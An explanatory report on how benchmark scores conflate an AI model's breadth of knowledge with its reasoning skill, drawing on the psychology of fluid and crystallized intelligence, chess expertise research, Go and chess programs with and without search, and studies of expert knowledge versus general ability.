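# Separating breadth of knowledge from reasoning skill in superhuman AI performance

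## Knowledge, reasoning and what a test score hides

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now beat human experts on many written examinations. A model may do so because it knows more than any person could learn, because it reasons better, or because it gets far more tries. A test score gives the share of right answers but usually doesn't show how the model reached them. This makes it harder to predict how the model will do on a problem nobody has written about yet, including for people who have to judge whether it could help with something dangerous.

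### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text from across the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what its weights store as opposed to what it reads in its input, comes from this stage. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good outputs. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so correctness can serve as the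 reward. Developers also train models to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text produced while working towards an answer. This text helps the model solve problems because, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains, a single pass through the network has a fixed depth and cannot in general run a procedure whose length grows with the problem. A model that writes down partial results can continue from them.

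A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Its usual weakness is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can answer from memory questions that the test's designers meant it to work out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built another version of the test using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

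### Knowledge, reasoning and search volume

Knowledge breadth is the number of facts, methods and worked examples a person or model can recall and use, and the number of fields they cover. Reasoning skill is the ability to derive something not already stored by combining or transforming information in several steps. Naming the capital of Peru takes only recall, while saying whether Lima or Nairobi is closer to the equator takes recalling two latitudes and comparing them, unless the person or model already knows the answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, based on how much a model must transform what it recalls to produce an answer, and places tasks on a continuum.

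Search volume is how many attempts or lines of thought a solver can try on one problem. A solver who is right one time in a hundred will probably get there within a few hundred tries, provided something can recognise the right answer when it turns up. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI in late 2024 by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times and then choosing among the results. (Nwadike and colleagues use "search" for something else: the way a single line of reasoning picks its next step, and decides when to stop, in the light of what it has found so far.)

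Knowledge and reasoning overlap. One example is the proof that at any party at least two guests know the same number of other guests. Most mathematics students have memorised the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole), but they still have to see that the guests are the pigeons and the possible numbers of acquaintances are the holes. With n guests, those numbers run from 0 to n − 1, which gives n holes for n pigeons, so the principle doesn't apply yet. The student must then notice that a guest who knows everybody and a guest who knows nobody cannot both be at the party, which removes a hole and completes the proof. A student new to this type of problem recalls the principle but has to work out the rest. After fifty such problems, the student also remembers to count acquaintances, and the same proof becomes mostly recall.

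Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model that has seen three school-style word problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand can treat the next as a pattern to complete. Training data can therefore weaken a reasoning test without containing any of its questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that reword a test problem or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They also trained models on such rewordings of half of a benchmark's questions. Accuracy often rose on the other half as well, by up to 22 percentage points, but mostly not on related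 benchmarks. The models that improved on the other half had learned more than a list of answers, and what they learned seems most like a stored method that works on a narrow range of questions.

Stored methods can also be very general. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe "grokking" in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones, typically while its internal complexity falls, because a compact procedure has replaced the memorised cases. The procedure is stored in the weights, as facts are, but the model can use it to derive answers that were never stored. Whether this counts as knowledge or reasoning is partly a matter of taste.

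### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists met the same difficulty in people. In 1943 Raymond Cattell proposed that adults have two kinds of mental ability. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying much on prior learning. Cattell described it as a general capacity to perceive relations, and said it rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized intelligence rests on acquired knowledge and practised skill, which Cattell described as "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". People first form these habits using fluid ability, but can later use them without fresh insight and keep them through most of adult life.

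*Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) uses the two men's letters to show that Cattell adopted and renamed a distinction made by Donald Hebb, who tested patients after brain surgery. One of Hebb's patients, who had lost his right temporal lobe, scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on non-verbal ones such as mazes and block patterns. Hebb remarked that an examiner who gave only the standard intelligence test could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong with the patient.

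John Horn, Cattell's former student, developed the theory further and gave an example of a problem that can be solved in two ways. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? A pupil who has learned algebra writes x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 and gets 100. A child too young for algebra may notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so the total must be 100. An examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell which method was used. Cattell held that intelligence tests measure the combined result of both abilities at every age. Definitions of fluid ability also vary. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* counts speed and memory among the fluid abilities, while some psychologists use the term only for reasoning.

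In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the pair to machines and defined both terms so that they can be measured. Crystallized intelligence is the performance a system reaches with very little thinking, for instance in a single pass through its network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement it gets from using its full capacity for thought. If a model answers 40% of a test correctly at once and 70% after a long chain of thought, the 40% is crystallized and the 30-point gain is fluid. The definitions fit game programs well. In AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, a network quickly proposed good moves, and a search through possible continuations made the program's play much stronger. Cotton-Barratt adds that what a system works out can become part of its stored knowledge, so it may later reach the same result with very little thinking.

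The subtraction is less clean for language models. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions, most of which need no derivation, to models whose thinking can be switched on and off. Thinking raised the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right, and in one case nearly doubled it. Some of the gain did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the repeated sentence "Let me think.", accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Under Cotton-Barratt's definition, all of this gain counts as fluid intelligence, though it is mostly better recall. A long chain of thought can also try several candidate answers, so the gain includes some search volume. "Fluid intelligence" in this sense is therefore broader than reasoning skill,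 and a large gain from thinking is weak evidence of reasoning unless one knows what the thinking was used for.

### What "superhuman" can mean

A claim that a model is superhuman needs a human comparison, which writers often leave out. The model may be better than a typical expert in a field, the best expert in that field, or any one person across all fields combined. Breadth of knowledge helps most with the last comparison.

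On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, a model can outscore specialists overall without matching them in their own fields. According to Andy Matuschak's notes *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, people with doctorates score about 65% in their own field and 34% outside it. If the three fields carry equal weight, a typical specialist averages about 44% on the whole test. A model that scored 60% in every field would comfortably beat that average but lose to the typical specialist in each field. Leading models score much higher (Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 92% by November 2025), above the typical expert even in the expert's own field. That score doesn't show how the model compares with the best physicist, or with anyone on a problem that takes a year. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that excellent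 performance on one type of task does not warrant assumptions of broad ability beyond it.

### Two models with the same score

A little arithmetic shows how much one score can conceal. Suppose that a question needs m facts and k steps of inference, that a model recalls each fact with probability p and gets each step right with probability r, and that all these successes are independent. Then

P(correct) = p^m × r^k.

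Model A has broader knowledge, with p = 0.95 and r = 0.80. Model B has p = 0.80 and r = 0.95.

| Facts needed (m) | Steps needed (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 6 | 24% | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 47% | 24% |

Models A and B tie on a benchmark of questions with two facts and two steps, so a buyer or regulator would have no reason to prefer one based on the scores. But B is right about twice as often as A on longer chains of inference, and A has the same advantage on questions that draw on many facts. Even with perfect recall (p = 1), A would get only 26% of the six-step questions right.

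Other values of p and r would produce the same tie. When m = k = 2, any model with p × r = 0.76 scores 58%, so the score determines only the product of p and r. A second test with a different mix of knowledge and reasoning can separate them. Dividing A's 24% on the second test by its 58% on the first cancels the knowledge term and leaves r^4, about 0.41. This gives r = 0.80, and p can then be calculated from the product. Real benchmarks are not labelled with m and k, but some test designers roughly separate knowledge from reasoning. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark in computer architecture, scores recall and reasoning questions separately to distinguish "don't know" from "can't reason". The leading models all did well on recall, while small models had gaps in it.

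The formula leaves out a lot. Successes are not really independent, since recalling one fact makes related facts easier to recall, and Gekhman and colleagues found that chains of thought containing an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. A model can also notice a mistake in its chain of thought and go back. When it does, r^k underestimates its chance of solving long problems.

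The values of m and k depend on the solver as well as the question. The party problem has several steps for a beginner and hardly any for a student who has done fifty like it. If A had stored a method that replaced the six steps with one more recalled item and a single step, its chance of answering the two-fact question correctly would rise from 24% to 69% (0.95³ × 0.80). From outside, this would look like a large improvement in reasoning, even though A's reasoning skill had not changed.

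The formula also allows only one attempt. Suppose both models get ten tries at the question with two facts and six steps, with a checker that recognises a right answer. Suppose also that a fact the model lacks stays missing every time, while its reasoning errors are independent across tries. A then succeeds 86% of the time and B 64%, so A now wins, although it lost badly on a single attempt. More tries would barely help B, because nearly all its remaining failures come from missing facts. The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this limit is less strict in practice, since repeated sampling and longer thinking both bring up facts that a model's first answer misses.

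## Stored patterns and calculation in chess experts

A chess player may find a strong move by recognising the kind of position on the board, or by working out what would happen after each promising move. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these two methods since the 1940s. Chess suits such experiments because researchers can easily rearrange the positions and, since the mid-1960s, have had a precise measure of players' strength in the Elo scale, which is based on tournament results. In *Expertise in Chess*, Gobet and Charness (2006) put masters at about 2200 points, grandmasters at about 2500 and the world's best players above 2800. One standard deviation is about 200 points, and by the usual Elo formula a player with that lead can expect to score about 76% against the weaker player, with a draw counting as half a point.

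Researchers can also measure both ways of finding a move. To test recognition, they show a position for a few seconds and ask the player to rebuild it from memory. To study calculation, which psychologists usually call search, they ask the player to think aloud, then count the moves considered and measure how far ahead the player looked. Calculation combines reasoning skill, which is needed to follow a line of moves correctly, with search volume, the number of lines the player gets through.

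Nobody can calculate a whole game. Even if a master narrowed every turn down to four plausible moves, a typical master game of 76 turns, 38 for each side, would have 4^76 possible sequences, or about 6 × 10^45. Moderately skilled players generate about four moves a minute when they analyse a position, so the quality of their analysis depends almost entirely on which moves they choose to look at.

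### De Groot's grandmasters

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, asked five grandmasters and five experts (strong players just below master level) to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. According to Gobet and Charness, his results, published in 1946, showed that the two groups looked about equally far ahead and considered similar numbers of candidate moves. This went against the popular belief that the best players see further ahead. Players in both groups rarely examined more than a hundred positions before deciding. But the grandmasters chose better moves, decided faster, and spent their time on more relevant lines.

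Strong players differed from weaker ones much more in their memory for positions. De Groot showed players a position from a master game they didn't know, for between 2 and 15 seconds, and then had them rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that his grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after at most five seconds, while his weakest player, roughly a good club player, barely reached 50%. De Groot concluded that masters owe much of their strength to a trained way of seeing the board, which gives them quick access to methods they have stored through years of study.

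The finding about calculation holds best among players who are already strong. Dennis Holding, a psychologist who became the main critic of recognition theories, objected that ten players were too few to reveal a difference, and later studies that included weaker players did find one. Neil Charness suggested that depth of calculation increases up to expert level and then levels off. But he also followed one Canadian player for nine years, while the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. Players who calculate to the same depth can still differ in reasoning skill, because two players may both look six moves ahead while one of them misjudges the position at the end.

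### Chase and Simon's recall experiments

If masters simply had better memories, they should remember any arrangement of chess pieces well. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested this with a master, a class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner. They used some positions from real games and made others by scattering the pieces from a real position randomly over the board.

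Each player saw a position for five seconds. On real middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. On real endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, the scores were closer, at about eight, seven and four. On the random boards, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

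The master complained that some of the real positions made little sense because they were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, and the scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine but recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so remembering whole games can't explain the result.

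The experiment had only one player at each level, and each player attempted only four random boards in the memory task. A sample this small is enough to show a large advantage on real positions, but it could easily miss a small one on random boards.

Chase and Simon also wanted to identify the master's chunks, the familiar patterns that an expert recognises and remembers as one unit. They filmed the players and timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to be related, in that they defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares, or were of the same colour and type. After longer pauses, the next piece was related to the last one only about as often as expected by chance. The same relations appeared among pieces that players placed after a single glance when copying a board in plain view, which suggests that the two-second cutoff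 identifies real units of memory. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour.

### From chunks to templates

Chase and Simon's chunking theory explains how such patterns could produce both good recall and good moves. A player who studies many games gradually stores common configurations of pieces, called chunks, in long-term memory. In the version Gobet describes, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. The player finds stored chunks through a "discrimination net", a branching series of tests of the board position, each taking about a hundredth of a second. When the tests lead to a match, a label for the chunk enters short-term memory.

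Short-term memory holds only about seven items, even for chess masters. Masters remember more of a board than beginners do because each item is a label for a familiar group of four or five pieces, whereas a beginner's item may be a single piece. Random boards break up these familiar groups and so remove most of the masters' advantage.

Chunks also help players choose moves, because they are linked to information about what to do. Recognising a weakened castled position, for instance, may bring to mind a standard attack. The player imagines making the first move and recognises patterns in the resulting position, which suggest the next move. Recognition guides calculation at every step, which would explain how grandmasters find better moves without looking at more of them.

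Early computer simulations suggested that a chess master needs 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, and later ones suggested at least 300,000 for a grandmaster. At eight seconds per chunk, learning 300,000 would take about 670 hours without breaks. This is compatible with practice records, which show that few players reach master level with less than 1,000 hours of serious study. Holding thought a much smaller store would be enough, because a player could use the same chunk anywhere on the board. However, mirroring positions or swapping their quadrants changed players' recall in ways that suggest the patterns are tied to particular squares.

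Chess players also memorise long sequences that belong to one opening and are of little use elsewhere. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) estimates that masters know about 100,000 opening moves, based on where players of different strengths departed from published opening theory. This knowledge is in addition to the chunks, and it can give a player the right move without calculation.

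Memory experiments soon cast doubt on the original theory. If a master held a position only as labels in short-term memory, a distracting task straight afterwards should have displaced many of those labels. Charness found in 1976 that such a task hardly reduced recall. Players could also remember several boards shown one after another, which should have exceeded the seven places in short-term memory.

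Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon therefore proposed template theory. A template is a larger pattern that grows out of a frequently used chunk. It has a fixed core of pieces and open slots, which the player can quickly fill with details of the current position. For example, a master might recognise the typical layout of an opening and then note only where a knight or a rook stands. Because the details go into a structure already in long-term memory, a distraction does little harm. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, report that the largest templates often contain a dozen or more pieces and mostly correspond to typical opening positions.

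The program CHREST implements the theory and learns patterns by scanning databases of games. With a net of 300,000 nodes, it recalled 85% of a position, compared with about 90% for masters. So stored patterns of this kind are enough to produce roughly master-level recall, but this doesn't show that people choose their moves the same way.

### The small advantage on random boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, used a new experiment and a combined analysis of earlier ones to show that masters recall random positions better than weaker players do. Textbooks had said for two decades that masters had no such advantage. Most of the earlier studies had found a difference in the masters' favour, but only two had enough data for it to be statistically significant. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific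 Perceptual Processing*, describe the advantage as very small but reliable.

Chunking theory can explain this advantage even if masters don't have better memories in general. Even a random board contains a few familiar arrangements by accident, and a player who knows 100,000 patterns will spot more of them than one who knows 1,000. Computer simulations with chunks alone reproduced the effect, though this doesn't rule out masters also having slightly better general memories. In a harsher test with 36 players, reported in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, stronger players still recalled more when the researchers randomised which pieces were on the board as well as where they stood.

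Recall experiments don't show how much chess strength comes from stored patterns, because players who have spent years on chess will have both more patterns and more practice in calculating. PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study of novices with the same problem. The students' ability to rebuild real positions accounted for 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings, while the time they spent planning did not predict their ratings. Better recall may have helped them win, or playing more chess may have improved both their recall and their ratings.

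### Playing with less time to calculate

A more direct approach is to limit players' thinking time. Recognition takes a second or two and calculation takes minutes, so a player who relies on recognition should play almost as well in a fast game.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon studied exhibition matches that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against national teams. He faced four to eight grandmasters and international masters at once, so he had much less time per move than they did. They found that he played only slightly below his tournament level. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, by Gobet, reports that with four more matches included, his median performance was 2682 points, but it varied a good deal, with an interquartile range of about 200 points.

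Kasparov's play in these matches would still have put him among roughly the six best players in the world. But his original loss was around 100 Elo points, and a player rated 100 points below his opponent has an expected score of only 36%. The data come from one exceptional player, who could still calculate at the boards where he thought it mattered most. They show that world-class play is possible with much less calculation, but not that it is possible with none.

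In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns studied ordinary players in three samples of blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal thinking time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Burns also found that blitz narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players, as expected if calculation normally adds to that gap. This effect was smaller at higher levels of skill.

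The 81% comes from a correlation, which compares the order and spacing of players and ignores their absolute level, so it is not the share of chess skill that comes from recognition. If blitz lowered every player's strength by exactly 300 points, the correlation would still be perfect. People who calculate well in three minutes probably also calculate well in five seconds, which would also raise the figure. Burns's result still counts against the view that top players differ mainly in slow calculation, because if they did, their rankings should change much more in blitz.

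### What extra thinking time adds

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst came to a different conclusion in 2003 by counting mistakes. They compared top grandmasters' slow games, which allowed about three minutes per move, with the same players' fast games at six Monaco tournaments, which allowed less than 30 seconds. A chess program checked each move and counted it as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one available. The grandmasters blundered 5.02 times per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 times in fast ones. In fast games played blindfold, where they had to keep the whole position in mind, the rate was 7.63.

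Chabris and Hearst called the difference between slow and fast games substantial and argued that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet considered the difference small, since the players lost more than five sixths of their thinking time and blundered only 37% more often. For a grandmaster playing games of 38 moves per side, that means about one blunder every four games instead of one every five. Gobet added that strong players usually lose through an accumulation of small errors, which a count of blunders misses. This objection also weakens his own interpretation, since calculation may prevent small errors. He acknowledged that nobody can say whether 37% is a lot without a numerical prediction from either theory.

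Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and colleagues (2012) studied individual decisions instead of whole games. They compared the move a player preferred at the start with the one chosen after deliberation, and had a chess program score both. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly with more thought, on easy and difficult problems alike. So experts' first ideas are good, but calculation still improves on them. The problems were tactical and had a clear best move, so calculation should help more on them than in quiet positions where several moves are about equally good.

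In an earlier experiment, Holding and Reynolds (1982) tried to test calculation without the help of stored patterns. They showed players partly randomised positions for eight seconds, tested their recall, and then gave them a few minutes to choose a move. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones but chose better moves. This is the best evidence in the dispute that strong players' skill still helps them when a position looks unfamiliar.

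The experiment still doesn't isolate reasoning. When Schultetus and Charness repeated it in 1999, they tested recall again after the players had chosen their moves, and this time the stronger players remembered more. Schultetus and Charness suggested that these players had formed new patterns while working on the problem, but better analysis could equally explain their better memory. Players may also draw on stored knowledge later in their analysis, because even a strange position can start to contain familiar arrangements after two or three imagined moves. Gobet and Simon argued in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that Holding's own theory, which explains skill mainly by search, lacks mechanisms that recognition could supply.

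Cutting thinking time therefore reduces recognition as well as calculation, because a player with less time considers fewer positions, and each position is another chance to recognise something. Gobet modelled this in a program called SEARCH. At roughly grandmaster level, with 150,000 chunks, the program generated 62% of the moves in its calculations from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from slower general rules. These proportions come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of players, but they show how a long calculation could consist mostly of recognition.

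### Masters outside their own openings

Strong chess players specialise in particular openings, and different openings lead to different kinds of middle game. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet used this to compare how the same player performs with more and with less knowledge of a type of position. They asked players of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings to recall positions and solve problems from both inside and outside their specialism.

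Players performed about one standard deviation better inside their specialism, in problem solving as well as recall. This is roughly 200 Elo points, or most of the way from master to grandmaster. They also considered fewer moves on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones, and followed each move further ahead.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the recall studies, since a player's intelligence, memory and general skill in calculation are the same in both conditions. The one-standard-deviation gap therefore measures an effect of specialised knowledge fairly directly, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining skill is reasoning. Outside their own openings, these players still had a large store of patterns common to all chess, so the gap is closer to a minimum for what knowledge contributes. Chess ratings also correlate with scores on intelligence tests, so general ability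 may account for part of the rest. Knowing more also made the same player look further ahead, which is a problem for anyone who uses depth to measure reasoning skill.

Stored patterns can also hurt performance. In *Inflexibility of experts*, chess players were given problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution often kept even experts from finding the better one, reducing their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. These experts could solve equally difficult problems when no familiar solution distracted them. A wrong answer on such a test may therefore result from an overly strong habit rather than a lack of reasoning skill.

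### Programs with and without search

Researchers can switch off calculation, or search, entirely in a computer program. Early programs relied on it heavily. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of positions per second and judged each with fairly little chess knowledge. CHUMP, a program from the 1990s, chose moves purely by recognising patterns. It played weakly, which Simon and Gobet attributed to its lack of search. Knowledge and search can partly replace each other, so programs may reach the same strength with different mixtures of the two.

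Modern Go programs allow a cleaner comparison, because the same trained network can play with or without search. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated it both ways. When the network played its top-ranked move without search, it reached 3,055 on an Elo scale for Go, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion using search. With search and five seconds of thinking per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Search therefore added 2,130 points, a gap at which the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

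The comparison measures what search adds to a finished network, but the network's own strength also came from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero used search to choose its moves, and the network learned to predict those choices. Much of what the network could later recognize without search had first been calculated with it.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on ten million games in which Stockfish, a strong chess program that does search, had evaluated the available moves. The network did not search through any sequence of moves, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, where ratings tend to run higher than official ones. It played far better than CHUMP, which had shown how weak pattern recognition could be on its own, but it drew on a much larger store of patterns, based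 on Stockfish's judgements. The network can also work things out within a single pass, so even its score without search is not a pure measure of memory.

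## What general ability adds to domain knowledge in human experts

Chess has fixed rules and recurring kinds of position, so it rewards stored patterns more than many other types of expert work do. Doctors and scientists more often face problems that match nothing in memory. *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989) describes thirty years of controversy over whether good thinking depends more on deep expertise in a specialty or on general strategies. A related dispute concerns general ability. General ability is roughly what intelligence tests measure, and it includes mental speed and the capacity to hold information in mind as well as reasoning skill. Most early research on experts favoured knowledge.

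### Physicists, doctors and young soccer experts

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by physical law. Six of them paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved using conservation of energy.

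In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 problems that combined the same objects with different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the final question, yet needed different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by their objects and story. He put two momentum problems under energy because their wording mentioned energy. A professor's sorting differed from the researchers' on only one problem.

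Experts thus seem to store methods under the principle a problem involves, so that recognising the principle brings the method to mind, much as recognising a chunk suggests a move in chess. But the doctoral students also took longer than the undergraduates over their first sort (45 seconds per problem against 30), so they may have been reasoning as well as recognising principles. They had also passed more rounds of academic selection and may have reasoned better to begin with. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of experts' success comes from knowledge.

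In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and their colleagues looked for a general reasoning skill in medicine. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018), they expected experienced doctors to be better at hypothetico-deduction, which means forming a few possible diagnoses early and then testing them against new information. Students turned out to use the same method. Experts differed from them in the quality of their hypotheses, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*.

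Elstein also found that a doctor's success on one case was a poor predictor of success on another. Researchers concluded from this "case specificity" that solving clinical problems depends much more on knowledge of the particular area than on general problem-solving skill, according to *Clinical competence* (2007). *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates* reports that correlations between cases are typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

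That conclusion is stronger than the correlations support. The finding is also commonly called "content specificity", and *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, by Norman, Tugwell and colleagues, points out that this label implies scores vary because each case needs different knowledge. But a single case is also a very short test, and scores on short tests are noisy. If any two cases correlate at 0.2, the standard formula for lengthening a test predicts that a doctor's average over ten cases would correlate with the average over another ten at (10 × 0.2)/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.71. So some doctors are consistently better than others, although one case is too small a sample to show it. Their advantage could come from reasoning skill or broad medical knowledge, and the correlations alone don't show which.

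Between 1977 and 1984, McMaster University's medical school in Canada rebuilt its course around clinical problem-solving as a general skill, partly under the influence of the neurologist Howard Barrows. Servant-Miklos reports that the school abandoned this approach in 1993, after many of its students had failed the national medical examination. This is some evidence against teaching reasoning separately from content, though an examination may depend more on recall than medical practice does.

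Wolfgang Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert (1989) compared knowledge and ability more directly by dividing schoolchildren into soccer experts and novices, and each group by high or low general aptitude. The children read or heard a story about a soccer match and answered questions about it. Experts with low aptitude remembered and understood more than novices with high aptitude, and aptitude made little difference among the experts. This is strong evidence that knowledge can make up for low aptitude when the task is to understand a familiar kind of story. However, understanding such a story needs only short inferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that take many steps.

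### Feigenbaum's knowledge principle

Computer scientists reached a similar view by building programs. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to write a General Problem Solver, meant to apply the same methods to any subject. Edward Feigenbaum, at Stanford University, argued that such methods were too weak for difficult practical work. His "knowledge principle" held that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its task, and only secondarily from its method of inference.

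Feigenbaum's evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Its method of inference was simple and not specific to medicine. Researchers later replaced the rules about infections with rules about lung function, producing a program that interpreted breathing tests.

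The program needed both its rules and a way to combine them to diagnose anything, so its dependence on the rules doesn't show that knowledge matters more than inference. For expert systems at the time, knowledge was harder to supply than inference. A simple inference procedure was good enough for many specialist tasks, while collecting the rules took years. The systems also broke down on problems their rules didn't cover, and those are the problems on which reasoning skill should matter most.

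### What ability tests predict

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to be better at chess, which we would not expect if knowledge were all that mattered. A 2016 meta-analysis of 19 studies by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and chess skill. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) compares this with the much higher correlations for measures specific to chess, such as 0.68 in one study. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in skill between players that each measure can predict, which is about 5% for cognitive ability and 46% for the chess-specific measure.

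Fluid intelligence correlated with skill at 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. But nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were young people, and the studies measured skill differently in the two groups. The gap therefore may not mean that ability helps beginners and then matters less as their knowledge grows.

The drop could also come from restriction of range, which lowers a correlation when the people in a sample differ little on one of the measures. Suppose that each extra IQ point adds half a point to a performance score, and that everything else, including practice and luck, varies with a standard deviation of 13 points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so differences in IQ spread performance by 7.5 points. The correlation is

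7.5 / √(7.5² + 13²) = 0.50.

Now suppose that a profession admits only people with high IQs, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5. Differences in IQ then produce a standard deviation of only 2.5 points in performance, and the correlation between the two falls to 2.5 / √(2.5² + 13²), or 0.19. Each IQ point still adds half a point to performance, but a researcher who tested only members of the profession might conclude that intelligence hardly matters there.

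Restriction of range probably can't explain the whole drop in the correlation between fluid intelligence and chess skill, from 0.33 among unranked players to 0.10 among ranked players. A narrower range of fluid intelligence would produce that drop on its own only if the spread among ranked players were less than 30% of the spread among unranked players. However, the ranked group also excludes weak players, which narrows the range of chess skill and lowers the correlation further.

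Go provides a better comparison, because one study covered players from beginners to professionals. Hiromi Masunaga and John Horn (2001) gave 263 players tests of fluid reasoning and asked them to choose moves in unfamiliar positions. Hambrick and colleagues report correlations between the two scores of 0.21 for beginners, 0.33 for intermediate players, 0.27 for experts and 0.18 for professionals. The correlations don't differ significantly, so the study gives no clear sign that ability stops mattering, although it included only 20 professionals. Fluid reasoning did not predict rank within any group. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that skilled players can steer real games towards familiar positions, whereas the test gave them new ones. If so, general ability makes the most difference when players cannot choose problems that suit their knowledge.

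David Hambrick and Randall Engle (2002) tested whether enough knowledge cancels the effect of differences in working memory, the capacity to keep information available while thinking about something else. Adults who knew varying amounts about baseball listened to simulated radio broadcasts of games and answered questions about them. Knowledge of baseball had a large effect on what they remembered. Working memory also helped, as much for people who knew a lot about baseball as for people who knew little.

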